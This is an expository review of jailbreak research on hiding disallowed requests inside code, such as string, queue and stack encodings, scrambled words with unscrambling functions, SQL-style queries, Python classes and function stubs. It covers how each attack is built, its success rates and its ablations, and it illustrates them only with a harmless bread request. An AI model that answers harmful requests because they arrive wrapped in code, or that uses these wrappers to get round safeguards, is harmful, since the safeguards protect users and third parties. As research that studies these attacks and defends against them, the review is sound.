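# Jailbreaks that wrap disallowed requests in code or mathematical notation

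## How models learn to refuse, and what a wrapper changes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally decline. Many jailbreaks work by persuasion, giving the model a role to play or a reason why the request is acceptable this once. Others change the form of the request but keep its meaning. The user stores the request in program code or restates it as a problem in set theory or logic, so it no longer looks like a request. The code or mathematics around it is the wrapper. Models that refuse the plain request have often answered the wrapped version, and the usual explanation starts with how developers build them.

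### Broad ability first, refusal later

In the first stage, pretraining, a network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks up whatever skills help it predict, without anyone choosing them individually. Most companies keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them in full for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from GitHub code and 2.6% from web pages about mathematics. Even at 6.9%, the code came to 409 billion tokens. A shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens was roughly one-fifth synthetic mathematics and one-fifth code. Half of that code was in a fill-in-the-middle format, where the model has to supply a missing section of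 a program.

Pretraining produces a base model that continues a Python file as readily as an essay and has no particular tendency to decline requests. Developers add that tendency by fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The model first learns to imitate sample answers. Later rounds push it towards the better of two answers, or reward it for good ones. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result as a mechanism by which a model identifies a request as harmful and then refuses it. A wrapper interferes with the first step, identifying the request as harmful.

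In the Olmo recipe, the supervised stage for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples. Just under 4% were safety data, compared with about 30% for coding and 42% for mathematics and science. Olmo is a research model, and a company with a public chatbot may well use a larger share of safety data, so we can't infer OpenAI's or Anthropic's proportions from the 4%. Safety data can include adversarial requests as well as direct ones. One of Olmo's safety sources is WildGuardMix, and *WildGuard* (2024) describes its training portion as a mixture of both kinds, harmful and harmless, from synthetic prompts, real conversations and human annotators.

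Still, the training material is mostly natural language. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *CodeAttack*, which introduced a code wrapper of the same name, that safety methods mainly train models to give safe natural-language answers to natural-language inputs, and that this training is not guaranteed to carry over to other kinds of text.

### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack more precisely. Given a prompt P that asks for something developers trained the model to avoid, the attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The paper's attacker has black-box access, so they can type into a chat interface and read the replies but can't see the model's weights or training data. The attacker also can't change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation)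 or edit earlier messages. A white-box attacker, by contrast, can inspect the model's internals and compute with them.

Code wrappers are at the low-resource end of this range. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list CodeAttack as needing only black-box access, with no feedback from the target and no other model to train or consult.

Most studies decide whether an attack worked by using a judge model, a language model or classifier that labels answers as harmful or not. Xu and colleagues define the judge as a function of the model's answer and the original plain request. They leave out the jailbreak prompt because the rewriting may have changed the wording too much for the judge to match it to the original intent. The judge therefore does not need to see the code in a wrapped request, and only checks whether the reply would have answered the plain request.

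The attack success rate (ASR) is then a simple average. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, let x₁ to x_N be the test prompts for a harmful behaviour y, let f be the target model, and let c be a classifier that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y), summed over i = 1 to N

Studies report an attack success rate (ASR) averaged over many behaviours. An ASR of 80% means the judge found a harmful answer in eight out of ten cases. The figure is specific to the combination of wrapper, model, test set and judge, and judges can disagree badly with one another.

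The test requests usually come from one of these public collections, which hold plain sentences for the attacker to disguise:

- AdvBench, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, contains about 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions.
- HarmBench contains 510 behaviours in seven subject categories, 400 of them text and the rest paired with images.
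- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic, so that a tester can also catch a model refusing too much.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes, and later work on wrappers took over their names.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things: continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and stay safe. A prompt can bring these goals into conflict. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and after that opening a refusal would be an odd continuation. With this instruction added to 32 harmful prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, GPT-4 gave an on-topic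 harmful answer 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a bare greeting, the rate fell to 6%, which suggests that the agreeable wording raised the rate.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle a kind of input but was never taught to refuse requests in that form. This can happen because pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety data. The paper's example is Base64, a standard way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, "bake bread" becomes YmFrZSBicmVhZA==. Large models seem to learn Base64 during pretraining. The paper's hypothesis is that safety training contains few if any requests written in it.

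Their measurements support the idea, but Base64, the best-known example of an unfamiliar input, had most of its effect only when the reply was encoded too. Asked in plain words, GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 prompts harmfully and Claude v1.3 none. When the request was in Base64 and the model was told to reply in Base64, the rates rose to 34% and 38%, or about 11 and 12 prompts. When only the request was encoded, the rates were 9% for GPT-4 and zero for Claude. They suggest that once a model has begun a reply in readable words, those words help steer it back towards refusing.

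GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the models tested, answered only 3% of the Base64 prompts harmfully, mainly because it couldn't understand them. Of its replies, 91% fell into a third category, "unclear", which covered such failures. Readers of a table that reports only success rates could mistake these failures for safety.

The two modes also combine. When the researchers added the agreeable opening to the Base64 prompt, along with rules against common refusal phrases, the rates reached 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude v1.3. A code wrapper combines the modes similarly, since it is both an unusual input and a task the model is inclined to complete.

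Wei and colleagues studied commercial models from outside, without access to their training data, and they describe their confirmation of this explanation as indirect. The explanation predicts which attacks should work, and variants of those attacks that remove the supposed cause do much worse. This is decent evidence, but it does not show what happens inside the model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both terms and attributes the second failure to safety training that overfits the patterns it saw. Its hypothesis is that disguises a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

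### Models that behave a little like interpreters

Base64 and other ciphers are forerunners of the code wrapper, but a more direct one appeared a few months before *Jailbroken*, in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. In that paper, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that the better a model follows instructions, the more it resembles an ordinary program. It may be more like an interpreter, the software that carries out a program step by step. The model doesn't actually run the steps, but it writes text that fits what running them would have produced, which is often good enough for short programs.

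In a harmless demonstration, they gave ChatGPT two variables, one holding the words "Write a Twitter thread" and the other " on inflation", and told it to join them and answer the result. ChatGPT wrote out the joined sentence and then the thread. This requires assigning values to variables, joining strings and following steps in order. A second prompt, about the price of eggs, tested whether ChatGPT could also choose between steps depending on a condition.

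Kang and colleagues compared these abilities to the "gadgets" of return-oriented programming, an attack that chains together fragments of code already in a computer's memory. If a model offers comparable pieces, then old techniques from computer security should have counterparts for models. The researchers tried three. Obfuscation misspelled sensitive words or replaced them with synonyms. Virtualization built up a fictional scenario over several messages. Payload splitting, the technique closest to a code wrapper, spread a request over several strings for the model to put back together, just as hackers break a malicious program into parts that each look innocent.

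The tests covered 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attack succeeded if it triggered none of the defences OpenAI had at the time: a filter on inputs, a filter on outputs, and the model's training to give useless answers to malicious prompts. Obfuscation and virtualization succeeded every time, and splitting succeeded in all but one scenario.

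Those numbers are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the defences blocked only 12 of the 25 scenarios before any attack. The scams and product promotions all passed, as did three of the five phishing scenarios. Splitting defeated 11 of the remaining 12, which is the reported 92%. The test also doesn't separate blocking by filters from refusal by the model. OpenAI patched many of the specific prompts after the researchers disclosed them, although modified versions still worked when the paper came out. The test was small and dates from early 2023, so the idea remains more relevant than the figures.

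To recognise a wrapped request, a filter seems to need to do about as much decoding as the model it protects. Kang and colleagues make a stronger argument, that a filter which only inspects prompts must have limits because nobody can predict in general what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it. Taken literally, this is too broad, since some wrappers only require joining two strings, which a filter could do as easily as the model does.

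### The parts of a wrapper

Ren and colleagues divided their wrapper into three components, and most other wrappers can be divided the same way, with slightly different names for the components. Suppose the plain request is "how to bake bread".

The *input encoding* turns the sentence into data. A program might add "how", "to", "bake" and "bread" to a list, one word per line, so that the request no longer appears as a sentence. The *reconstruction step* makes the model recover the request, for instance through a half-written function meant to join the words back together. The *output slot* is where the answer goes, such as an empty list named "steps" that the model is to fill. By adding "mix flour and water", "knead" and "leave to rise" to complete the program, the model answers the question. In a mathematical wrapper, symbols and definitions encode the request, and the worked solution it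 asks for is the output slot.

Each part is plausibly connected to the failure modes above. The encoding may make the request look less like the sentences on which the model learned to refuse. The empty list resembles the gaps that models learn to fill during training on code, so the tendency to complete the task may compete with the tendency to refuse it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction step contributes to both effects, because including a function for the model to write makes the whole prompt look more like the code in the training data.

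The model usually fills the slot with ordinary text. The bread answer would be the same recipe without its brackets, and Ren and colleagues extract the contents from the output structure before passing them to the judge. Wrapping a request in code is therefore different from asking a model to write malicious software, where the program itself is harmful and the request may be in plain English. HarmBench files requests for malicious software under cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion, one of its seven subject categories, and a wrapper can contain a request from any of the seven.

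A third line of research is easy to confuse with the other two because it also reports attack success rates for models that write code. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) studies programming requests that emphasize convenience or flexibility until the model neglects security, and it reports a 98.1% success rate for one type of these requests on GPT-5.2-chat. Success here means that the model wrote insecure code for a task that looked legitimate, so the rate doesn't measure whether the same model would answer a harmful question hidden in a list.

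## Requests stored as program data

In 2023, Kang and colleagues tried payload splitting, which puts pieces of a request into a few variables and keeps the rest of the prompt in ordinary English. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) also lists it under the name "token smuggling". In 2024, two groups framed the whole task as a programming exercise. In CodeAttack, the model has to write the code that reassembles the request. CodeChameleon scrambles the words by a rule and includes the code for unscrambling them in the prompt. Both attacks worked on most models of the time.

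### A string, a queue and a stack

CodeAttack can store a request in three ways. For the bread request, fragments of the three look like this:

```
request = "how to bake bread"    # string

words.append("how")              # queue: first word goes in first
words.append("to")

words.append("bread")            # stack: last word goes in first
words.append("bake")
```

The string holds the whole sentence in one variable, so anyone skimming the prompt would still read "how to bake bread". A queue is a list whose items come out in the order they went in. It keeps the word order but puts each word on its own line, inside an instruction to add it to the list. In a stack, the last item added comes out first, so the words have to be added in reverse and the first word in the program is "bread". Ren and colleagues ranked the string closest to ordinary language, followed by the queue and then the stack.

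The code the model has to write in the reconstruction function depends on the encoding. For a string, the function only needs to pass the text along. For a queue, it joins the words from the front, and for a stack, it takes them off the end one at a time. No computer runs the function, so the model has to work out the sentence itself.

A comment describes the steps that belong in the empty output list. Ren and colleagues reasoned that safety training probably includes few examples in which the harmful part of a task is filling in a list.

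Apart from the encoded words, the template stays the same for every request, so a short script can swap in a new sentence.

### Results by encoding

Ren and colleagues published the work in August 2024, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but most of the eight models they tested date from 2023. The models were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude Instant, Claude 2, two sizes of Llama 2, and Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code. They gave each model the 520 AdvBench requests in all three encodings, once each, with the temperature at zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies.

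GPT-4 was the judge model. Extracting the list's contents before judging seems to have been sensible, because when GPT-3.5 was asked to assess its own answers, it rated 40% of them harmful in their original code form and 84% after extraction. To check GPT-4's judgments, people rated answers from three of the models to a subset of 50 requests, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 95% to 98% of cases.

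These are the attack success rates. The last column simply picks out the highest figure in each row.

| Model | String | Queue | Stack | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Instant | 89% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% | 88% |
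| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Code Llama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% | 93% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% | 87% |

The paper's main claim is that CodeAttack gets past the safety training of every model more than 80% of the time. This holds only if one chooses the best encoding for each model, and even then the older GPT-4 only just reaches 80%. The string encoding falls well short of 80% on five of the eight models, the queue on three, and the stack on both sizes of Llama 2. The stack is the best single encoding, with an average success rate of 78%.

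Llama 2 is weakest against queues and Claude 2 against stacks, which also affects the comparison with other attacks. Ren and colleagues point out that CodeAttack needs only one try per request, while the results for most rival attacks are the best of several. That is true of each column in the table, but an attacker can't know in advance which data structure works best against a given model, and would have to try more than one to find out.

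Even so, the gap between CodeAttack and the older methods was large. CipherChat, an attack that writes requests in a cipher, averaged 9% on the same eight models. None of the rival attacks in the paper exceeded 4% on either Claude model, although most of those figures came from an earlier paper that used the same judge. In a plain-text control on the subset of 50 requests, the newer GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave no harmful answers.

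### Does distance from ordinary language explain the pattern?

The averages rise from string to queue to stack, and Ren and colleagues concluded that safety training carries over less well as the input looks less like natural language. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) re-ran CodeAttack on twelve mostly newer models and found the same order, at lower rates of 36%, 40% and 56%.

Only three of the original eight models, the two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2, show a rise at both steps. For these three, moving from a string to a queue, which splits the sentence into separate lines, added between 6 and 20 percentage points. Moving from a queue to a stack, which reverses the words, added another 48 to 52. For Llama 2, by contrast, splitting the sentence raised the rates by 50 points or more, and reversing the words lowered them again.

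Attacks on GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and Code Llama had high success rates with every encoding, though these rates were also lowest with the stack. It would be odd if a less familiar input had made these models more careful, and Ren and colleagues found from the replies that the smaller models had trouble reading a stack. These models tended to treat the first word of the request as the whole task, which made their answers worse. With the bread request, that would be like writing a program about "how". Misunderstanding a request lowers the success rate just as refusing it does.

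As the encoding gets stranger, at least some models become less likely to refuse the request, but models also become less likely to understand it. A capable model loses little understanding, so the attack succeeds more often, whereas a weaker one may refuse less but also understand less. The averages combine these effects and would change with a different mix of models, so I would be wary of reading the rise from 51% to 78% as a general law about distance from natural language.

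### Replacing parts of the program with comments

To find out which parts of the wrapper mattered, Ren and colleagues swapped two of them for comments, the plain-English notes programmers leave in code. One version replaced the function the model had to write with a comment telling it to join the words. The other replaced the list the model had to fill with a comment asking for the steps. They tested both versions on four models using the subset of 50 requests, so each request is worth two percentage points.

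| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | Claude Instant | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, full wrapper | 90% | 12% | 92% | 24% |
| String, comment instead of function | 94% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| String, comment instead of list | 82% | 6% | 42% | 10% |
| Queue, full wrapper | 90% | 32% | 86% | 36% |
| Queue, comment instead of function | 88% | 4% | 74% | 34% |

Both the list and the function helped the attack on most models. Without the list, the success rate on Claude Instant fell by more than half. Without the function, the queue version succeeded on GPT-4 for two requests out of 50, down from 16. Removing either part hardly changed the results for GPT-3.5, and removing the function from the queue version led to only one fewer success on Claude 2. Some of the other differences are also small. On GPT-4, the string version succeeded six times with both parts and one or three times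 with one part removed.

The string rows are the most informative because the sentence is fully readable in all of them. Claude 2 went from one harmful answer to 12 when it had a function to write, but that function had nothing to decode, so better concealment can't explain the increase. The increase fits the researchers' other suggestion, that more real code in a prompt strengthens the model's tendency to complete programs. Two further tests, one changing the programming language and the other putting a harmless sorting routine before the wrapper, gave results broadly consistent with this.

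Replacing the function with a comment also changed the character of the replies. Claude Instant tended to work ethical advice into its steps, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 more often replaced the task with a harmless one. In the paper's example, a request for a fake news article that might cause panic became a request for a list of healthy eating habits. The model still filled in the program's list, without an explicit refusal. Ren and colleagues took such substitutions as a sign that safety training had taken effect. This seems likely, since a model that had only misread the request would have had little reason to choose such a harmless topic.

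Every version in the table is a program, so the experiment compares more code with less code. It also leaves out the stack, the most effective encoding against GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it doesn't show how much the function and the list contribute when the stack is used.

### CodeChameleon's scrambled words

A cipher works as a disguise only if the model knows it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64 showed. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by rearranging a sentence according to newly invented rules and giving the model the reverse rule along with the result.

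The paper calls this "personalized encryption", but there is no secret key, and anyone who reads the prompt can undo it. The words stay intact, but one of four rules changes their order or arrangement. The table shows the bread request under each rule and the success rates on three sizes of Llama 2.

| Rule | "how to bake bread" becomes | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse order | bread bake to how | 70.7% | 63.5% | 46.2% |
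| Word length | to (1), how (0), bake (2), bread (3) | 75.5% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Odd and even positions | how bake to bread | 73.5% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Binary tree | "to" at the top, "how" to its left, "bake" to its right, "bread" below "bake" | 86.5% | 76.0% | 74.5% |

The word-length rule sorts the words from short to long and attaches each word's original position, counting from zero. The odd-and-even rule lists every other word, then the remaining words. The binary tree puts the middle word at the top and half the sentence on either side, then arranges each half the same way.

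The prompt presents the scrambled request as a problem for a half-finished program to solve. It includes a complete function that reverses the scrambling. As in CodeAttack, the model only reads this function, and nothing runs it. Two other functions are incomplete, one meant to break the problem into smaller tasks and the other to give a solution to each. Instructions in ordinary English tell the model to recover the request, write it out and complete the program.

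CodeChameleon's prompt also includes rules against refusing, including a ban on words that often appear in refusals, much like the rules Wei and colleagues used. The attack therefore combines an unusual input with an older technique, pressuring the model to comply.

Lv and colleagues tested the attack with 820 requests, the 520 from AdvBench and another 300 from two smaller collections. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' majority verdict on 93 of a sample of 100. The attack's success rate averaged 77.5% over seven models, compared with 48.6% for the best of the six rival attacks.

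The newer GPT-4 had the highest rate, 86.6%, followed by Llama 2 7B at 86.5% and GPT-3.5 at 84.8%. The larger versions of Llama 2 were at 76.2% and 74.5%. The two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, had the lowest rates, 68.7% and 65.4%. Vicuna was still not a safe model, since PAIR, an attack in which a helper model keeps rewording a request, succeeded against it more than 90% of the time.

The rates for Llama 2 in the main results match those for the binary tree almost exactly, so the headline figure probably reflects that rule. Simple reversal had the lowest rates on all three model sizes, 28 points below the binary tree on the 70B model.

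### What each part of CodeChameleon adds

Lv and colleagues tested six versions of their prompt on the three Llama 2 models. They wrote the instructions in either code or ordinary text, and paired each kind with a plain request, a scrambled request, or a scrambled request plus the reverse rule.

Unscrambled requests rarely got harmful answers, whether the surrounding instructions were text or code. The paper reports that scrambling raised the success rate by 24% with text instructions and 63% with code instructions, though these figures appear to be percentage points. Code instructions had a higher success rate than text instructions in every setting, most clearly on the two smaller models.

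Leaving out the reverse rule lowered the success rate by 39%, 47% and 30.5% on the 7B, 13B and 70B models. These large drops show that the rule helped the models interpret the request. A fair number of attempts still succeeded without it, because Llama 2 could often interpret a jumbled sentence with no instructions for unjumbling it, much as a person can guess what "bread bake to how" is about.

Because no ablation removed the rules against refusing, which appeared in both the code and the text instructions, their contribution remains unmeasured.

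One test compared the request that each model wrote out after unscrambling with the original. The wording matched exactly in only 0% to 14% of cases, depending on the model and the rule, but GPT-4 judged that the two versions had the same aim in 86% to 97%. For example, a model might turn the scrambled bread request into "Explain how to make bread", which keeps the meaning but changes the wording.

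A computer running the reverse function would have scored 100% on both counts, so the comparison of models to interpreters, which inspired much of this work, needs some qualification. Llama 2 seems to have used the function as a hint about how the words had been rearranged, and then written a plausible sentence from them. The exact-match test is harsh, since even a trivial change to the wording counts as a failure, but trivial changes alone seem unlikely to explain rates this low.

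Understanding the request did not determine whether a model would answer it. With the reverse-order rule, Llama 2 70B recovered the meaning 90% of the time, and the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time. With the binary tree, it recovered the meaning 88% of the time, but the attack succeeded 74.5% of the time, so something other than comprehension must explain the difference. Lv and colleagues attribute it to the tree hiding the request better, which is plausible, but they did not independently measure how well each rule hides a request.

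### What the two designs ask of a model

CodeAttack relies on knowledge the model already has. The program doesn't explain that a stack returns its items in reverse order, and the model has to write the code that handles this. CodeChameleon requires less prior knowledge but more reading, because the model is given a finished function and has to understand what it does. This makes it possible to use arrangements that no model has seen in training.

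CodeAttack's stack and CodeChameleon's reverse-order rule happen to arrange the bread request the same way, as "bread", "bake", "to", "how". CodeChameleon also supplies the code for unscrambling, but this gave it no consistent advantage on the two Llama 2 models that the papers have in common. It did better than CodeAttack on the 7B model (70.7% against 54%) and worse on the 70B model (46.2% against 70%). The comparison is rough because the requests and surrounding instructions differ, but it gives no sign that either approach is better in general.

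The designs also differ in when the request becomes readable. CodeChameleon has the model write it out in plain words before answering. Models often did not refuse even then, and the attack had high success rates. Lv and colleagues suppose that a model checks a request's intent before it starts answering. If so, the check could miss a request that becomes readable only later.

This weakens one of their arguments for the method, which is that safety training could hardly cover every custom rule because anybody can write a new one. A model that learned to reconsider a request after writing it out wouldn't need to have seen the rule before.

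CodeAttack provides clearer evidence than CodeChameleon about the effect of code itself. It includes no list of forbidden words and no instruction to avoid refusing, so its results depend less on open pressure on the model. CodeChameleon provides better evidence about comprehension because it checked how the models interpreted the request.

Both sets of results come from older models. Anthropic retired Claude Instant in November 2024 and Claude 2 in July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to retired models fail. The GPT models were versions from 2023, and newer generations have replaced Llama 2. On later models, CodeChameleon has succeeded much more often than CodeAttack. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) measured average success rates of 28% for CodeAttack and 85% for CodeChameleon on eight models. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu,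 Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of 1% to 11% for CodeAttack and 12% to 71% for CodeChameleon on four models from late 2025.

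## Requests posed as functions to complete, queries to answer or programs to simulate

CodeAttack and CodeChameleon split up or reorder the words of a request. Three later attacks, QueryAttack, BreakFun and CodeMimicry, leave the words mostly readable and rely more on what code is for. A database query retrieves information, a program produces output, and an unfinished function needs to be completed. In each attack, the model can do the task properly only by answering the disallowed question.

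### The model as a database

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Making Them a Malicious Database*, introduced QueryAttack, which treats a language model as if it were a searchable database. (This is a different Zou from the one who led the AdvBench paper.)

A query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, names the information to fetch, the table to look in and a condition that entries must meet. QueryAttack breaks a request into three matching pieces: the content wanted, a category where it might be found, and a modifier that specifies what the content is about. For "how to bake bread", the content could be "baking method", the category "baking catalogue" and the modifier "bread". No such catalogue exists, so the model answers from what it learned in training.

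The category is the only piece that doesn't come from the original request. It completes the query, gives the model some guidance about the answer, and always names something harmless. The researchers had GPT-4 split the requests, and described the task as routine text processing so that GPT-4 would not refuse.

The researchers also fit the same three pieces into web addresses, which, like SQL queries, are used to fetch something from a named place, and into seven general-purpose programming languages, including Python, Java and C. Those languages have no special syntax for looking things up, so the attack uses ordinary commands for reading input and printing results. The code doesn't have to do anything useful when run, as long as it looks enough like a query for the model to recognize the request.

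The query comes with text in ordinary English that explains how to read its three pieces, gives worked examples and presents the conversation as educational. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker can leave out the examples when the model reads code well.

QueryAttack has an input encoding and an easy reconstruction step but no output slot, because the model replies in ordinary prose. Its success is a little surprising, since Base64 requests rarely worked on GPT-4 when it replied in plain words. Replying in readable words may steer a model back towards refusing, but not often enough here to stop the attack.

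### QueryAttack's results

The main experiment used the 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the thirteen models tested. The "any language" column covers queries in any format, and appears to count a request as successful if at least one format worked.

| Model | Best single language | Any language |
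|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96% | over 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 74% |

The second column uses the best language for each request, so it overstates what a single prompt can do. This favors the attack even more than picking CodeAttack's best encoding for each model, and an attacker would need several tries per request to match it. With a single language, QueryAttack's 82% on GPT-4 is practically the same as CodeAttack's 81% with a stack.

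The gap between the columns is 23 points on Llama 3.1 8B, so a fair number of requests that failed in the best language succeeded in another one. Whether this model refuses a query depends partly on how the query is written.

Outright refusals were rare when the attack could use any language. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 3% of the requests and Llama 3.1 70B about 4%, according to a check for common refusal phrases. Most of the remaining failures must have been answers that the judge scored below the maximum.

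Zou and colleagues suggest that a language further from ordinary English probably makes the attack stronger, as Ren and colleagues had concluded about CodeAttack's encodings, but the evidence is thin. On three of the four models tested, the choice of language made little difference to the average harmfulness score. Only Llama 3.1 70B refused noticeably more often when the query was written in SQL or as a web address, the two formats that read most like English. The comparison also keeps the English explanation around the query, so it doesn't separate the query's effect from the explanation's.

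OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, resisted the attack better than the other models. To save money, the researchers tested it on only 50 AdvBench requests, with no restriction on the languages the attack could use. It gave fully harmful answers to 25 of the requests (50%), with an average score of 3.66 out of 5. On the same 50 requests, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against the November 2023 version of GPT-4, even though it could use only three languages.

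The researchers think this suggests that reasoning may help a model defend itself. That makes sense because the query is so easy to translate, and a model that restates it in plain words while reasoning has a second chance to recognize the request. But o1 also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, including its safety training, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs. Their version of QueryAttack had a success rate of 84.0% on GPT-4, compared with the original 82.2%. The agents had access to the original code, and GPT-4 again judged the responses. The similar results show that another group can repeat the measurement, but they don't independently test whether GPT-4 judges accurately.

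### A program whose output is the answer

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas introduced BreakFun, a jailbreak in which the attacker shows the model a short Python program and asks, hypothetically, what the program would print.

The program contains a class, which is a template for a kind of object. A class for recipes might specify that each recipe has a name and a list of steps, without containing any recipes itself. To describe what would appear on the screen, the model has to make up a recipe's name and steps. If the program's text also mentions baking bread, a bread recipe is the obvious choice. The answer to the request therefore appears in the simulation, in the fields of the made-up object.

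The comparison between models and interpreters fits less well here, because a class definition doesn't determine a recipe in the way that the code in CodeAttack and CodeChameleon determines what the hidden sentence says. The attacker describes the task as predicting a program's output, but the model is doing something closer to filling in a form.

Two other parts surround the class. One is a friendly opening that makes the question look educational. The other is a long set of instructions to reason step by step about the program, which makes the task more demanding and spreads the harmful part through a long technical answer. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas kept both parts the same in every test but adapted the class to each of the ten harm categories in JailbreakBench, with some help from a language model.

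The researchers tested the attack on 13 models with the JailbreakBench requests. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer gave specific, usable details. Vague answers counted as failures, as did harmless substitutions, such as filling in the object with instructions for a cake. Three human experts classified every response, and the majority decided the final label.

The average attack success rate was 89%. It was about 98% for the seven open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, and about 78% for the six hosted models, which they accessed through an API. Attacks involving malware, economic harm and disinformation succeeded on almost every model. Requests about physical harm or sexual content failed more often, and nearly all of those failures were on API models.

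Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas call the difference between the API and open-weight models a "guardrail divide". Most of it comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against which the attack succeeded 25% of the time. Success rates against the other five API models ranged from 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for Kimi-K2. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the API average would be about 89%, equal to the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, the most resistant open-weight model. A company's safeguards can evidently make this attack much less successful, but only one company's model in this sample showed that effect.

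### What the class definition contributes

To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas changed or removed them one at a time. They used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B, and reported these averages:

| Version of the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 94% |
| No friendly opening | 86% |
| One general class for all ten harm categories | 74% |
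| No step-by-step instructions | 72% |
| Tailored class with neutral field names | 66% |
| No class definition | 35% |

The class definition matters most. Without it, the rate falls by 59 points, even though the friendly opening and step-by-step instructions remain. Pressure and distraction alone therefore don't explain the attack, at least on these models.

The remaining 35% is harder to interpret because none of the versions was the plain request by itself. The figure includes both what these models would have answered anyway and the effect of the other two parts.

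The row with neutral names shows the effect of the class's structure without its descriptive wording. The researchers kept the tailored class but gave every field an uninformative label. The rate fell to 66%, about halfway between the full prompt and the version without a class. The models often still carried out the simulation but filled the object with harmless content. The structure seems to get the model to take on the task, and the names indicate what details belong in each field.

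The names may pull the model towards harmful content, as the researchers believe, or they may make its answers more specific, or both. Specific answers are more likely to count as successes under the judging rule. The version with one general class gives some support to the second explanation. It kept meaningful names and still produced instructions instead of refusals, but the instructions were less explicit and fewer counted as successes.

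The researchers tested only Python classes, and they argue that the mechanism needs executable code that would create a new object. They exclude plain data formats such as JSON, which can't be run, and SQL, because a query returns existing entries and leaves the model nothing to invent. QueryAttack shows that SQL can still carry a harmful request, but through a different mechanism, in which the model treats its own knowledge as the entries.

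### Unfinished classes with a description

CodeMimicry, published by Liang and colleagues in September 2026, returns to code completion. It mainly uses function stubs, which have a name and a description but no body. Programmers routinely leave stubs for themselves and for coding assistants. A stub described as working out the stages of baking bread is a prompt for the model to write those stages in the body.

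In CodeMimicry, the stub belongs to an unfinished class, and its description carries the intent of the request. A helper model, DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiments, writes the class from the plain request and adds supporting functions and realistic parameters so that it looks like part of an ordinary software project. The target model then receives the code with a fixed English instruction to complete it. If a judge model rates the answer as not harmful enough, the helper model tries again, for up to five attempts in total.

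On 50 AdvBench requests, the attack success rate averaged 96.25% over eight models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, at 90% each. GPT-5-chat was at 96%, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at 100%. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were at 96% and 98%. On HarmBench requests, the average was nearly the same, at 96.07%, but Claude Sonnet 4 was further below it, at 74%.

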